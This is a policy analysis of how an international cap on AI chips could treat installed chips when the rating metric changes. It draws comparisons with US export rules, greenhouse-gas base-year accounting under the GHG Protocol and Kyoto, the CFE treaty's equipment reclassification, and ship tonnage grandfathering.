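Export rules and stock limits treat installed chips in opposite ways by default. A new export rule that doesn't mention installed chips leaves them alone, because nobody is exporting them. Under a national cap, officials still have to calculate the country's total after the revision, and they must use either the old rating or the new one for each chip. Grandfathering is possible, but the treaty has to provide for it. If the treaty defines the total as the number of chips times "the rating in force", the natural reading is that every chip gets the new rating immediately. The MIRI draft's cluster limit has the same default, so its lack of a transition rule matters.

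One American proposal mixes the two approaches. In 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, called for a "rolling technical threshold" for chip exports. American companies could sell China only chips slightly better than those Chinese companies could mass-produce, and the US would aim to hold China's total AI computing power to about 10% of its own. That target includes chips China already has, but the US would pursue it only by controlling new sales.

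The choice of metric would matter a lot. Suppose, for simplicity, that China owned only the mix of Ascends that Huawei is making in 2026, that the United States owned only B300s, and that China's total was exactly 10% of the American total by 8-bit operations. The same chips would put China at about 12.6% by memory bandwidth and 6.7% by TPP. Switching to memory bandwidth would therefore put China well over the limit, while switching to TPP would give it room to buy many more chips.

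If China did go over, Washington could stop selling it chips until the American stock had grown by about a quarter, and no Chinese company would have to switch anything off. But Washington couldn't stop Huawei from making more, so the 10% would be a target rather than a real cap. China is already above it, at about 14% of the American total, according to Epoch AI's estimates of each country's share.

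### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, may go further than its predecessors. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres abroad, and controls on shipments to China did little to prevent this. The new rule therefore requires a licence for chips going to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) classes the licence requirement as an end-use control, meaning that whether a licence is needed depends on what the chips are for. The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced.

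The limit is 12 million TPP per data centre or group of linked data centres, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). That is about 758 H100s or 222 B300s. According to the same report, facilities that already serve the affected companies have 90 days to get a licence, which would be until February 17, 2027. If that is right, a data centre that bought its chips legally years ago could need a licence to keep renting them to the same customer.

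But accounts of the 90 days differ. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes them as time for companies with "pending or ongoing chip sales" to obtain licences, and that sounds much more like an ordinary export rule. The bureau's summary also refers to exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, but not to chips that stay where they are. An operator who carries on without a licence may therefore risk losing future deliveries more than the right to run the chips it has.

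Even on the broader reading, the rule restricts who can use the chips but keeps TPP as the metric, so it doesn't re-rate them. An operator over the limit could comply by dropping its Chinese customers and renting the same chips to someone else. A country over a national cap couldn't do this, because the cap counts its chips no matter who uses them.

But the rule does set a limit, and a later change of metric could push operators over it. A data centre renting 750 H100s to Chinese companies is using 11.9 million TPP of its 12 million. If the bureau adopted a new metric that raised the H100's rating by just 2% and kept the limit at 12 million, the operator would exceed it without buying any more chips. The bureau would then have to decide whether to give the operator another 90 days.

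## When does emissions accounting recalculate the past, and when does it leave it fixed?

When a treaty that caps computing power changes its metric, its members have to decide which rating each installed chip gets. Greenhouse gas accounting offers two opposite precedents. In both, a company or country promises to limit emissions relative to a past year, and a better method later changes the estimates. Companies usually recalculate the past year's emissions. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emission limits for industrialised countries, members calculated each country's allowance once from its past emissions and then kept it fixed, although the estimates kept changing.

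### When companies restate their base year

A company that wants to show it is cutting emissions first picks a base year to measure from. It usually follows the rules of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a partnership of businesses, NGOs and governments. More than 10,000 companies have validated climate targets based on emissions inventories that follow these rules, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026).

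The current corporate rules date from 2004. In the edition that WBCSD, one of the partnership's two conveners, keeps online, three kinds of event oblige a company to recalculate its base year if the effect is significant:

- The company merges, buys or sells a business, or moves an emitting activity in or out of house.
- It changes its calculation method or gets better data, such as a more accurate emission factor (the number that converts an activity, like burning a litre of diesel, into emissions).
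- It discovers errors.

Organic growth or decline never triggers a recalculation. If a company makes more cement or closes a plant, the amount of carbon dioxide entering the atmosphere changes, and the comparison should show that change. A merger, by contrast, only moves existing emissions from one company's books to another's.

In one of the standard's examples, a company called Gamma emits 50 tonnes in its base year and 60 a year later because output has grown. In year three it buys a factory that emits 20 tonnes, up from 15 in the base year. Gamma's total is now 80 tonnes, 60% above its original base year. Because the factory was already emitting 15 tonnes in the base year under another owner, Gamma raises its base-year figure to 65 tonnes. The increase is then 23%, which is how much emissions rose across all the sites together. If the factory had opened after the base year, Gamma would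 have left the figure at 50.

A company also leaves its past figures fixed when a new emission factor reflects a real change in emissions. Electricity gets cleaner as wind farms replace coal plants, and GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* advises companies to use the factor for the year in question. A lower factor for 2026 therefore doesn't change a company's 2015 figure. The company restates that figure only if it learns that the 2015 factor was wrong.

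For AI chips, installing more is organic growth, finding unregistered ones is correcting an error, and adopting a new metric is a change of method.

### A 30% cut under a new emission factor

Suppose a firm emitted 100 units in its base year, promised a 30% cut and now emits 70. Scientists then publish a better emission factor, which raises the estimates for both years by 10%.

| Calculation | Base year | Current year | Cut |
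|---|---|---|---|
| Old factor in both years | 100 | 70 | 30% |
| New factor in both years | 110 | 77 | 30% |
| New factor in the current year only | 100 | 77 | 23% |

If the firm restates both years, it has still met its target. If it restates only the current year, it appears to have missed the target by 7 units, although nothing has changed at its factories.

If a revision multiplies the current emissions figure by a and the base-year figure by b, the ratio of current to base-year emissions is multiplied by a / b. A promise defined by that ratio stays the same when a equals b. Leaving the base-year figure unchanged means b is 1.

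In practice a and b often differ. Hunt, Baybar and Leach (2026), in *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 1, Meeting #12*, give the example of a Company X that cut its emissions by 12%, from 1,000 tonnes to 880. Better data then lowers both figures by 5%, to 950 and 836, and the cut is still 12%. But the company then sells a subsidiary that emitted 200 tonnes in both years. Removing the subsidiary from both figures leaves 750 and 636, and the cut becomes 15.2%.

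The subsidiary had made no cuts, so removing it from both years raised the company's average reduction, even though the sale did not lower emissions. The restated comparison is fair, since it covers the same operations in both years, but a company that had promised a 15% cut would go from missing its target to meeting it.

### The 5% threshold

Recalculating old figures costs money and requires auditors to check them again, so companies ignore small changes. Under the 2004 rules, each company chooses and discloses its own significance threshold, and an outside verifier checks that the company follows it. The rules don't recommend a specific threshold, although WBCSD's edition mentions that the California Climate Action Registry used a cumulative change of 10% of base-year emissions.

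The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which validates corporate climate targets, is stricter. It requires a threshold of 5% or less (Hunt, Baybar and Leach, 2025, *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 1, Meeting #11*). A draft of the SBTi's next standard would count several events together if their combined effect reached 5%.

A threshold allows some distortion. If the new factor in the example had raised emissions by 4.9% instead of 10%, the firm could have left its base year at 100 while reporting 73.4 for the current year. Its 30% cut would have looked like 26.6%. Small changes can also add up to a large one. Five successive increases of 4% raise a figure by more than a fifth, and a firm that applied the threshold to each increase separately would leave that shift uncorrected.

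At an August 2026 meeting on the standard's revision, a participant pointed out that an error can be too small to trigger recalculation and still decide whether a company has met its target. This problem would be worse under a compute cap, because a country that had filled its cap would always be at the point where a small error could decide whether it complied. So would the owner of exactly 16 H100s under the MIRI draft.

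### What the working group has settled so far

The GHG Protocol is rewriting the 2004 rules with ISO, the international standards body. A working group of outside experts has voted on most of the questions about base years, but its votes are not binding and the text is still a draft.

The group agreed on a few points fairly early. Hunt and colleagues report that 43 of 47 members wanted to require every company to have a threshold, and 36 of 51 wanted it to be a number. They also report that 41 of 47 wanted to abolish the "rolling" base year, which lets a company move its base year forward at regular intervals. Some members worried that companies could use it to hide poor results.

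The latest votes are in the minutes of the August meeting, GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #8* (2026). In the table, "for" includes members who wanted minor edits.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a threshold of 5% at most | 24 | 6 | 5 |
| Recommend recalculating in the year of a merger or sale | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Allow recalculation in the following year or when data arrive | 30 | 0 | 1 |
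| Recommend estimating missing base-year data | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow a new base year if data are missing | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| Allow a company to acknowledge the change without recalculating | 29 | 3 | 1 |

The 5% would be a recommendation, so a company could choose a different threshold. Some members objected to writing any number into the standard. Others doubted that 5% suits "scope 3" emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and customers and are much harder to measure. In June, a smaller subgroup had split ten to four between 5% and 10% for scope 3, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 1, Meeting #14* (2026).

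Timing was more contentious than the August vote suggests. In March, seven of the subgroup's 13 voters opposed recommending recalculation in the year of a merger or sale (GHG Protocol, *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 1, Meeting #12*, 2026). One reason was that a buyer rarely has a full year of data from a business it has just acquired, and several members preferred to wait for the first full year of ownership. The wider group kept both the recommendation and the option to wait.

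Missing data caused the sharpest disagreement. A company may buy a factory whose old fuel records no longer exist. Under the draft, the preferred method is to estimate base-year emissions from a reliable recent inventory, scaled by something like revenue. If that isn't possible, the company can start again with a new base year, and as a last resort it can say that it hasn't recalculated. In 2025 the subgroup had voted eight to five against that last option for mergers and sales, and in August a member still warned that it could undermine consistency.

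The group had not decided whether a company testing for significance should offset an acquisition that raises emissions against a sale that lowers them, or exactly when a series of small changes should trigger a recalculation. A narrower majority also wanted companies to test each scope separately and recalculate only those over the threshold. Of the 36 members, 17 would require this, nine would recommend it and seven opposed it.

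A compute treaty could do without most of the rules for missing history, because a recount needs data only on the chips a country has now. But it would need a rule for cumulative changes, since three revisions that each raised a country's total by 2% would together raise it by about 6%.

### How Kyoto fixed a country's allowance

The Kyoto Protocol also measured emissions against a base year, usually 1990. But Article 3 of the treaty converted each country's percentage into a quantity, called the assigned amount, for the five years from 2008 to 2012:

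assigned amount = percentage of base-year emissions allowed × base-year emissions × 5

Britain's share of the European Union's joint target was a cut of 12.5%, which allowed it 87.5% of its base-year emissions. Those emissions were 779.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so its assigned amount was 0.875 × 779.9 × 5, or about 3,412 million tonnes.

Under Decision 13/CMP.1, which the treaty's members adopted in Montreal in 2005, each country submitted its emissions inventory and a calculation of its allowance, called the assigned amount, and a team of international experts reviewed them. If part of the base-year estimate fell short of the agreed methods and the country didn't fix it, the reviewers could substitute a deliberately cautious figure, which for a base year meant a lower one and so a smaller allowance. After the review, the UN climate secretariat recorded the assigned amount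 in a database, and the amount stayed fixed for the whole period.

Countries submitted a new inventory every year, covering all years back to the base year. When their statisticians improved an estimate, they recalculated the whole series. The base-year figure in the inventory could therefore change, but the allowance calculated from the earlier figure stayed fixed.

Suppose a country had base-year emissions of 100 units and promised to cut them by 8%. Its five-year allowance was fixed at 460 units, and it emitted exactly 92 a year. Better data on its farms then raised the estimates for every year by 3%. Its five-year total became 473.8 units, 13.8 over its allowance, although its emissions were still 8% below the restated base year of 103. If the new data had lowered every estimate by 3%, the country would have had 13.8 units to spare without any further cuts.

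This was in a way a defect, but members had good reasons to accept it. Governments needed to know before the period ended how much they could emit. Each country also issued one unit for every tonne of its assigned amount and could sell units to other countries. If a revision had later reduced the allowance, the seller might already have sold units it no longer had a right to.

Article 5 of the treaty also limited the mismatch. When members revised the agreed methods for estimating emissions, the revision counted towards compliance only in commitment periods adopted afterwards. During a period, a country could still improve its own data and apply the methods already agreed in more detail.

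### New warming factors for a new period

The treaty used the same approach for warming factors, formally called global warming potentials. A warming factor measures how much a tonne of a gas heats the planet, here over 100 years, compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. It lets members add up emissions of different gases, much as a rating lets them add up different chips.

Decision 2/CP.3, adopted alongside the Protocol in 1997, required countries to use the warming factors that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, had published in 1995. Those factors counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The IPCC raised the figure to 23 in 2001 and to 25 in 2007, both before the first commitment period began. Countries still counted methane at 21 until the end of 2012, because Article 5 applied the same rule to warming factors as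 to methods.

For the second period, from 2013 to 2020, Decision 4/CMP.7 raised methane's warming factor to 25 and lowered nitrous oxide's from 310 to 298. The effect on each country depended on its mix of gases, just as the effect of a new chip metric depends on a country's mix of chips. If carbon dioxide made up 80% of a country's old total and methane 20%, the total rose by 3.8%. If each made up half, it rose by 9.5%. Members calculated the new allowances from base-year emissions restated with the new factors, so the change applied to both the allowances and the emissions counted against them. The IPCC raised methane's factor again in 2013, to 28, but it stayed at 25 under Kyoto until the second period ended.

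Company accountants seem to want similar consistency. In June 2026, 14 of 16 subgroup members supported recommending the same warming factors for the base year and the current year, according to GHG Protocol. But a company can adopt new factors at any time and restate its base year if the effect is significant, while Kyoto's members had to wait for a new period.

### Correcting the forest reference levels

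For forests, Kyoto's members came closer to the corporate practice. Many managed forests absorb more carbon than they release, and much of this would happen whatever a government did. So in the second period, countries were generally credited or debited only for the difference between their forests' reported net emissions and a reference level. For most countries, the reference level was a projection of what those net emissions would have been anyway. Members listed the levels in an appendix to Decision 2/CMP.7, adopted in Durban in 2011.

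A projection from 2011 would soon have become inconsistent with the inventories. The decision therefore required countries to use consistent methods for the reference level and the reported figures. If a country recalculated the historical data behind its reference level, it had to apply a "technical correction" and explain it.

For example, a country whose forests absorb 22 million tonnes a year against a reference level of 20 million earns credit for 2 million a year, or 16 million over the eight years. A new survey then finds that its trees grow faster than previously estimated, which adds 5 million tonnes a year to both the historical and current estimates. Without a correction, the country would compare 27 million with 20 million and claim 56 million tonnes of credit over the period, mostly because of the better survey. Correcting the reference level to 25 million keeps the credit at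 16 million.

The country applied the correction when it did its accounts and left the number in the appendix unchanged, so members didn't have to renegotiate the decision after every forest survey. Under the IPCC's 2013 guidance, a country could correct for data and methods but couldn't revise the policy assumptions behind its original projection.

### From emissions to chips

Members of a compute treaty can keep using a relative limit after a revision if they restate both terms. This makes the comparison consistent, but it gives the same answer as before only if the revision changes both totals in the same proportion. Company X's result changed even though it restated both terms, and the same would often happen with chips. Under the proposal to hold China's computing power to about 10% of America's, for example, a new metric would change China's share even with both totals restated, because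 the two countries own different chips.

An absolute cap has no baseline to restate, so new ratings change a country's total but not its cap. Kyoto had the same mismatch, but the compute treaty lacks the protection of Kyoto's Article 5, and a new metric could easily change the total by more than a better farm survey would. The treaty therefore needs its own rule. Members could freeze the ratings until they next negotiate the caps, as Kyoto did with methane, or adjust the caps in the accounts, as Kyoto did with forest reference levels.

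The forest rule is attractive because it would let members improve the metric mid-period without any country gaining or losing. This could also be a weakness if members change the metric because the old one missed something they now worry about, such as how well an H20 runs AI agents. If they then corrected each country's cap for the full effect of the change, a country that had bought many H20s would keep all the headroom the old metric gave it.

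Freezing the ratings for eight years would give chip designers plenty of time to work around the metric, as Nvidia did with the H20. This problem doesn't arise with methane, because nobody can redesign it to count for less.

The analogy's biggest weakness is that emissions are a yearly flow, while chips are a stock that lasts. Kyoto's members could count methane emitted in 2012 at 21 times carbon dioxide and methane emitted in 2013 at 25 times because no tonne belonged to both periods. A chip installed in 2027 could still be running in 2033, so it would count towards the cap both before and after a revision in 2030. Even if a new period began with the revision, members would still have to choose between the chip's old rating and its new one.

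A flow is also easier to bring back under a limit than a stock. The Kyoto Protocol limited countries' total emissions over five years, so a country that emitted too much in 2009 could make up for it in 2011. A country over a compute cap has to retire chips, unless the treaty gives it relief, because the chips it already has still count even if it buys fewer next year.

Kyoto had one lasting stock, the allowance units that countries hadn't used by the end of 2012. Members let countries carry many of these into the second period, with restrictions on their use, and each unit still stood for one tonne although methane now counted for more. This resembles grandfathering, except that an allowance unit is used up once it covers a tonne of emissions. A chip with an old rating would take up less of the cap than it would under the new metric for as long as its owner kept it running.

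## How did the treaty on conventional forces in Europe take equipment out of its count?

Tanks and aircraft stay in service for decades, so a treaty that limits them has to deal with equipment already in service, as a cap on AI chips would. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) let members take some of their existing weapons out of the count if they physically altered them and let other members check the result. The Soviet Union also tried to take army equipment out of the count by transferring it to other services, mainly the navy. The other 21 members rejected this, and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to offset most of the equipment with extra cuts.

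### Equal ceilings for two blocs

Sixteen NATO countries and six Warsaw Pact countries signed the treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. It limited five categories of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains and set the same ceilings for each bloc. Members had 40 months after the treaty entered into force to meet the ceilings. The ceilings in the table come from the British foreign ministry's print of the text, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (FCDO, 1993). The other figures are those members declared in November 1990, according to an official American history on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website.

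| Category | Ceiling for each bloc | NATO's holdings | Warsaw Pact's holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 25,091 | 33,191 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,453 | 42,949 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,620 | 26,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,939 | 8,372 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,736 | 1,701 |

The treaty counted every item as one, so a Soviet T-34 tank from the Second World War took up as much of its bloc's ceiling as a modern American M-1 Abrams. In the terms of a compute treaty, each weapon had a rating of either 1 or 0.

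Simonet (2025), in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, credits the treaty with helping to eliminate more than 72,000 pieces of equipment and with over 5,500 inspections in its first two decades, but it no longer works. Members relaxed some of its regional limits in 1996 and signed an updated version in 1999, but only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine ratified the update. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, calling Finland's entry into NATO and Sweden's pending membership the last straw.

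The NATO members then suspended the treaty too, and Kazakhstan did so in December 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The German Federal Foreign Office points out that the NATO members' suspension doesn't terminate the treaty, and notices in the database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* show that several governments wanted to be able to resume it. Resumption looks unlikely, because on December 5, 2026 the head of Russia's delegation at the Vienna arms control talks ruled out negotiations with the West on conventional weapons until they address the causes of the present crisis (Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026)).

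### From definitions to a list of names

The treaty defines each category of equipment by technical features. A battle tank, for example, is a tracked armoured fighting vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn through 360 degrees. Artillery must have a calibre of at least 100 millimetres.

The negotiators settled in advance most questions about whether a particular vehicle met a definition. They listed the models that counted in an annex, reproduced in FAS's *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*. Under its "type rule", a listed name covers every version of that model, so the entry "M-60" includes the M-60A1 and the M-60A3.

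Members also exchanged technical data and photographs of each type from the side, front and top. The photographs had to be black and white and 13 by 18 centimetres, with a measuring rod marked in half-metres beside the equipment. Inspectors could compare these records with what they found at a base.

When a new type or version of a weapon entered service in the treaty area, its owner had to notify the other members and supply the same data and photographs. Within 60 days, members had to begin updating the list in the Joint Consultative Group, a committee of all the members. These updates didn't count as amendments, so national parliaments didn't need to ratify them, according to the US government's analysis of the treaty, also on FAS's website.

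A compute treaty could add new chips to its table in much the same way. But a CFE update mostly meant deciding which category a new weapon belonged to. The members of a compute treaty would also have to agree on a number for each new chip, which would affect how many of those chips a country could own.

### Look-alikes and the MT-LB

Armies use the same basic vehicle for many jobs. One version may carry infantry into battle while another, almost identical from the outside, is a mobile command post full of radios. The CFE treaty counted the first as an armoured combat vehicle but left out the second, which it called a "look-alike".

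A look-alike had the same chassis as a limited vehicle and a similar exterior, but it had no gun of 20 millimetres or more and was built or modified so that it couldn't carry an infantry squad. It also had to be on a separate list in the protocol. Any unlisted version counted, even if it couldn't do the job of the standard vehicle. The Soviet BTR-40, for instance, had one listed look-alike, a command version, so every other BTR-40 counted. Members had to supply a photograph of a look-alike's interior showing the feature that set it apart.

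Some vehicles that the treaty left out of its count were still dangerous. The look-alikes included versions of the American M113 armed with anti-tank missiles, which the treaty didn't limit because they didn't carry infantry squads.

The hardest case was the Soviet MT-LB, a light armoured vehicle that could carry troops but mostly towed anti-tank guns. The Soviet Union wanted to exclude it from the treaty. The negotiators agreed to count it unless its owner removed the squad's seats on the left-hand side and welded ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. The Soviet Union reported that it had already altered all but 1,300 of its 10,200 MT-LBs in this way. The alteration kept 8,900 vehicles out of the count, equal to almost 30% of the whole bloc's ceiling for armoured combat vehicles.

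### How a combat aircraft became a trainer

The Warsaw Pact had to cut 1,572 combat aircraft to reach its ceiling. Some of its aircraft were two-seat versions of older fighters and bombers, used mainly for training but still able to carry weapons. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification of Specific Models or Versions* (FAS text) let owners disarm these aircraft instead of scrapping them.

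Only seven models qualified: the Su-15U, Su-17U, MiG-15U, MiG-21U, MiG-23U, MiG-25U and UIL-28. Unlike the list of limited weapons, this list was final, so no models could be added later. Each country could reclassify up to 550 aircraft, including no more than 130 MiG-25Us, and had to finish within the 40 months. If the Soviet Union had reclassified the full 550, that would have covered about 35% of the Warsaw Pact's excess.

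The procedure had several steps:

1. By the treaty's entry into force, the country told the other members how many aircraft of each model it planned to reclassify.
2. At least 42 days before disarming the first aircraft of each model, it sent them a diagram of the weapon systems, a list of the parts it would remove, and photographs of each part's position before and after removal.
3. It removed the weapon mounts, the controls for selecting and firing weapons, any aiming equipment that the aircraft didn't need for navigation or flight, and the electronic warfare and reconnaissance systems. If a mount was part of the airframe, the country had to make it unusable. It also had to remove the wiring for these systems or, where that wasn't practicable, cut sections out of it.
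4. It certified that the aircraft no longer had any of these parts. Other members could inspect the aircraft at this stage, and the country couldn't refuse.
5. Within seven days of finishing, it reported the serial numbers, the dates and the units that would receive the aircraft.
6. The other members then had 30 days to object that something was unclear.

An aircraft that had never had the listed parts could skip the disarming and go straight to certification. Every aircraft still counted until the process was complete. The first aircraft of a model that needed disarming therefore counted for at least 72 days after the notice in step 2, even if the work took no time.

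Inspectors couldn't watch the disarming, but they could check the finished aircraft, and these inspections didn't count against their country's quota. Countries also kept reporting reclassified trainers in the annual exchange of data, and inspectors who later visited a base could look inside the aircraft. This made it harder for an air force to secretly put the weapons back.

If any member objected during the objection period, the aircraft continued to count until the members resolved the matter. According to the US analysis, one country could delay a reclassification, or even prevent it, by objecting and refusing to settle. The Joint Consultative Group could discuss the dispute but couldn't simply overrule the objector.

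All seven models were Soviet designs. NATO's air forces trained on two-seat versions of modern fighters such as the F-16, which the analysis describes as too valuable to disarm. NATO also had less reason to disarm its trainers, since it was already 861 aircraft below its ceiling.

### Different rules for helicopters

Helicopters required finer distinctions because armies often used the same model for attack and support. The annex in FAS's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Categorisation of Combat Helicopters* divides them into three groups. Specialised attack helicopters, such as the American Apache, always counted. Multi-purpose attack helicopters also counted, but their owners could convert them into combat support helicopters, which didn't count.

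To convert a helicopter, the owner had to remove the mounts for guided weapons and their fire control and aiming systems, including the wiring. Unlike a disarmed trainer, the helicopter could keep its guns and unguided rockets. The 42-day notice, certification and 30-day objection period were the same as for aircraft, but there was no final list of models and no limit on the number of conversions. Each helicopter's manufacturer's serial number also had to be permanently stamped on a main part of the airframe so that inspectors could identify it later.

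Some helicopter models, including the Soviet Mi-8 and the British Wessex, appeared on both the attack and the support lists. A country that owned both versions of such a model had to count each helicopter that had any of the guided-weapon equipment, and could leave out those that had none. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis* notes that the country could also choose to count the unequipped ones.

Under one special exception, the Soviet Union could leave up to 100 Mi-24R and Mi-24K helicopters out of the count. These belonged to a specialised attack type, but the Soviet Union had equipped them for tasks such as reconnaissance and sampling for chemical weapons. Any beyond the limit of 100 would have counted, whatever equipment they carried.

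### Army tanks in the Soviet navy

Members exchanged their data in Vienna the day before they signed the treaty. American officials soon estimated that the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 items too low. Most of this gap was legitimate, because the Soviet Union had moved a huge amount of equipment east of the Urals, outside the treaty area. These moves, along with destruction, exports and conversions, had cut the number of Soviet tanks in the area from 41,580 in July 1988 to 20,694.

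A smaller discrepancy was much harder to resolve. The Soviet high command had reassigned three of the army's motor rifle (mechanised infantry) divisions to naval forces and had created new coastal defence forces with hundreds of tanks. The Soviet Union argued that the treaty didn't cover naval units. Its count also left out the armoured personnel carriers used to guard its nuclear missiles, which it called internal security equipment.

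| Service | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence forces | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |

The treaty's text contradicted the Soviet reading. Under Article III, every item in the area that meets a definition counts, apart from a short list of exceptions such as museum pieces, weapons awaiting export, and certain vehicles and helicopters of internal security forces. The list doesn't include the navy. The 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet reading, and in February 1991 the United States announced that it wouldn't submit the treaty to the Senate for ratification. According to the official history on FAS, Secretary of State James Baker told his Soviet counterpart that of the 22 signatories "only one has changed the rules."

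General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, brought new proposals to Washington in May 1991. On 14 June the Soviet Union made a legally binding statement in Vienna, and the other signatories accepted it. The navy could keep the equipment, but it had to count toward the Soviet Union's limits. The overall Soviet tank limit was 13,150. If the 933 tanks in the coastal and naval forces hadn't counted, the country could have kept 14,083, or 7% more.

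The Soviet Union promised to cut a further 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery, the same numbers it had placed in those forces. Of the armoured vehicles, 753 were MT-LBs that it would convert into look-alikes. Inside the treaty area, it had to destroy or convert half of the 933 tanks, which came to 466.5. The Soviet negotiators called half a tank "absurd" and agreed to 467, according to FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments*.

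Neither side formally gave up its interpretation of Article III. But under the Soviet statement, all land-based equipment in the limited categories would from then on count "irrespective of assignment" unless a specific exception applied.

The personnel carriers used to guard the missiles stayed out of the count. American experts accepted this partly because they worried about the security of Soviet nuclear weapons if the country became unstable. But the exemption covered no more than 1,701 vehicles, and the Soviet Union couldn't replace them with more heavily armed ones. So the treaty's members were willing to exempt equipment because of its role, but only by agreement and, in this case, up to a fixed number. In other cases, the owner had to physically change an item, move it out of the area or get rid of it to take it out of the count, and couldn't just relabel it.

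### What would count as disarming a chip?

A government could relabel chips even more easily than tanks. It could transfer a data centre to its weather service, or announce that 100,000 H100s would only run inference, and the chips could go back to training large models the next day. A compute treaty could borrow the Soviet statement's rule and count chips regardless of who owns them or what they are used for. If members wanted to exempt hospitals, for example, they could agree on a maximum number of exempt chips.

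Altering a chip permanently is harder than removing a weapon mount. An H100's memory sits in the same package as its processor, so removing it would probably destroy the chip. The equipment that links chips in a server or rack is easier to remove, but also easier to put back, so inspectors might have to confiscate or destroy it. Manufacturers can permanently disable sections of a chip by blowing fuses inside it, but they normally do this before the chip leaves the factory.

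Software limits are the cheapest option and the least convincing. In 2021 Nvidia restricted how fast its RTX 3060 graphics card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, but within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the restriction. A government that wanted to remove a limit from its own chips would presumably make a deliberate effort to do so.

If there were a reliable way to alter chips, the CFE's procedure could work fairly well for certifying the change. The owner would describe the change in advance, inspectors would test the altered chips and record their serial numbers, and the old rating would apply until the other members had had time to object. A compute treaty with only a few powerful members would also need someone to settle objections. Otherwise the United States and China could each keep the other's altered chips in the count indefinitely.

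The look-alike rule would also be useful. Nvidia and Huawei each sell several versions of the same basic chip, and a treaty could give an unlisted version the highest rating in its family until its owner showed that the rating should be lower. This would put the burden of proof on the country with the information.

### Where the comparison fails

Reclassifying a MiG-21U removed it from the count entirely, so inspectors only had to check that certain parts were missing. An altered chip would usually still count, but at a different value, and someone would have to measure the difference.

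Suppose a country owns 100,000 chips rated 1.0 and is 40,000 units over its cap. Under the CFE's all-or-nothing approach, it would have to take 40,000 chips out of the count. If slower links reduced a chip's rating to 0.6, the country could instead alter all 100,000 and keep using them. But if tests then showed that the altered chips deserved a rating of 0.65, the country would still be 5,000 units over. A partial reduction is less wasteful, but members would have much more to argue about, including how to rate the altered chips.

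A more basic difference is that reclassifying an aircraft reduced the number of items in a category that counted, while the category's rating stayed at 1. Re-rating a chip changes its rating but leaves the number of chips the same.

The closest CFE equivalent to re-rating installed chips would have been a change to the treaty's definitions. If members had lowered the calibre threshold for artillery from 100 millimetres to 80, the 81- and 82-millimetre mortars that many of their armies used would have immediately started to count. Every member would have had to approve and ratify such an amendment, and they never made one. The CFE therefore shows how an owner can lower its count by changing its equipment, but it offers no precedent for a count that rises because members changed the rule.

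## Should installed chips keep their old rating?

Grandfathering is probably the easiest option to agree on, because installed chips keep their old rating and no country goes over its cap on the day the metric changes. But each country's total stays wrong for as long as its old chips run. The error hardly matters if the country's stock keeps growing at today's pace, because the old chips soon make up a small part of it. Under a cap that stops the growth, they could still make up most of the total years later. An exemption with an end date is therefore better than one that lasts for the life of the chip.

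### When does an old rating end?

Members could let a chip keep its old rating for its whole life, until a fixed date, or until the owner upgrades, moves or sells it.

Governments have combined several of these rules for ships. Port fees and many safety rules depend on a ship's tonnage, which countries used to calculate in different ways. The 1969 *International Convention on Tonnage Measurement of Ships* introduced a common method, which new ships had to use from 1982. An existing ship kept its old tonnage for another twelve years unless its owner substantially altered the ship or asked for the new measurement. Owners who asked for it couldn't switch back. The twelve years ended in July 1994, but according to RISK4SEA's *Guidelines for Port State Control under TONNAGE 1969*, the owner of an older ship can still ask to use its old tonnage under the conventions on safety, pollution and crew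 training.

Twelve years is a reasonable period for a ship. Few AI chips stay in service that long, so the same period would in effect exempt most chips for life.

If an upgrade ends the old rating, the treaty has to define an upgrade. New software doesn't change a chip's specifications, but faster links between servers could matter under a metric that counts links. Members may want owners to move scattered chips into monitored buildings, but owners will prefer not to move them if that ends the old rating. Sales within a country don't change how much computing power it has, so there is little reason for them to change its total. But if chips sold abroad kept their old rating, countries near their caps would pay extra for used chips because they counted for less than new ones.

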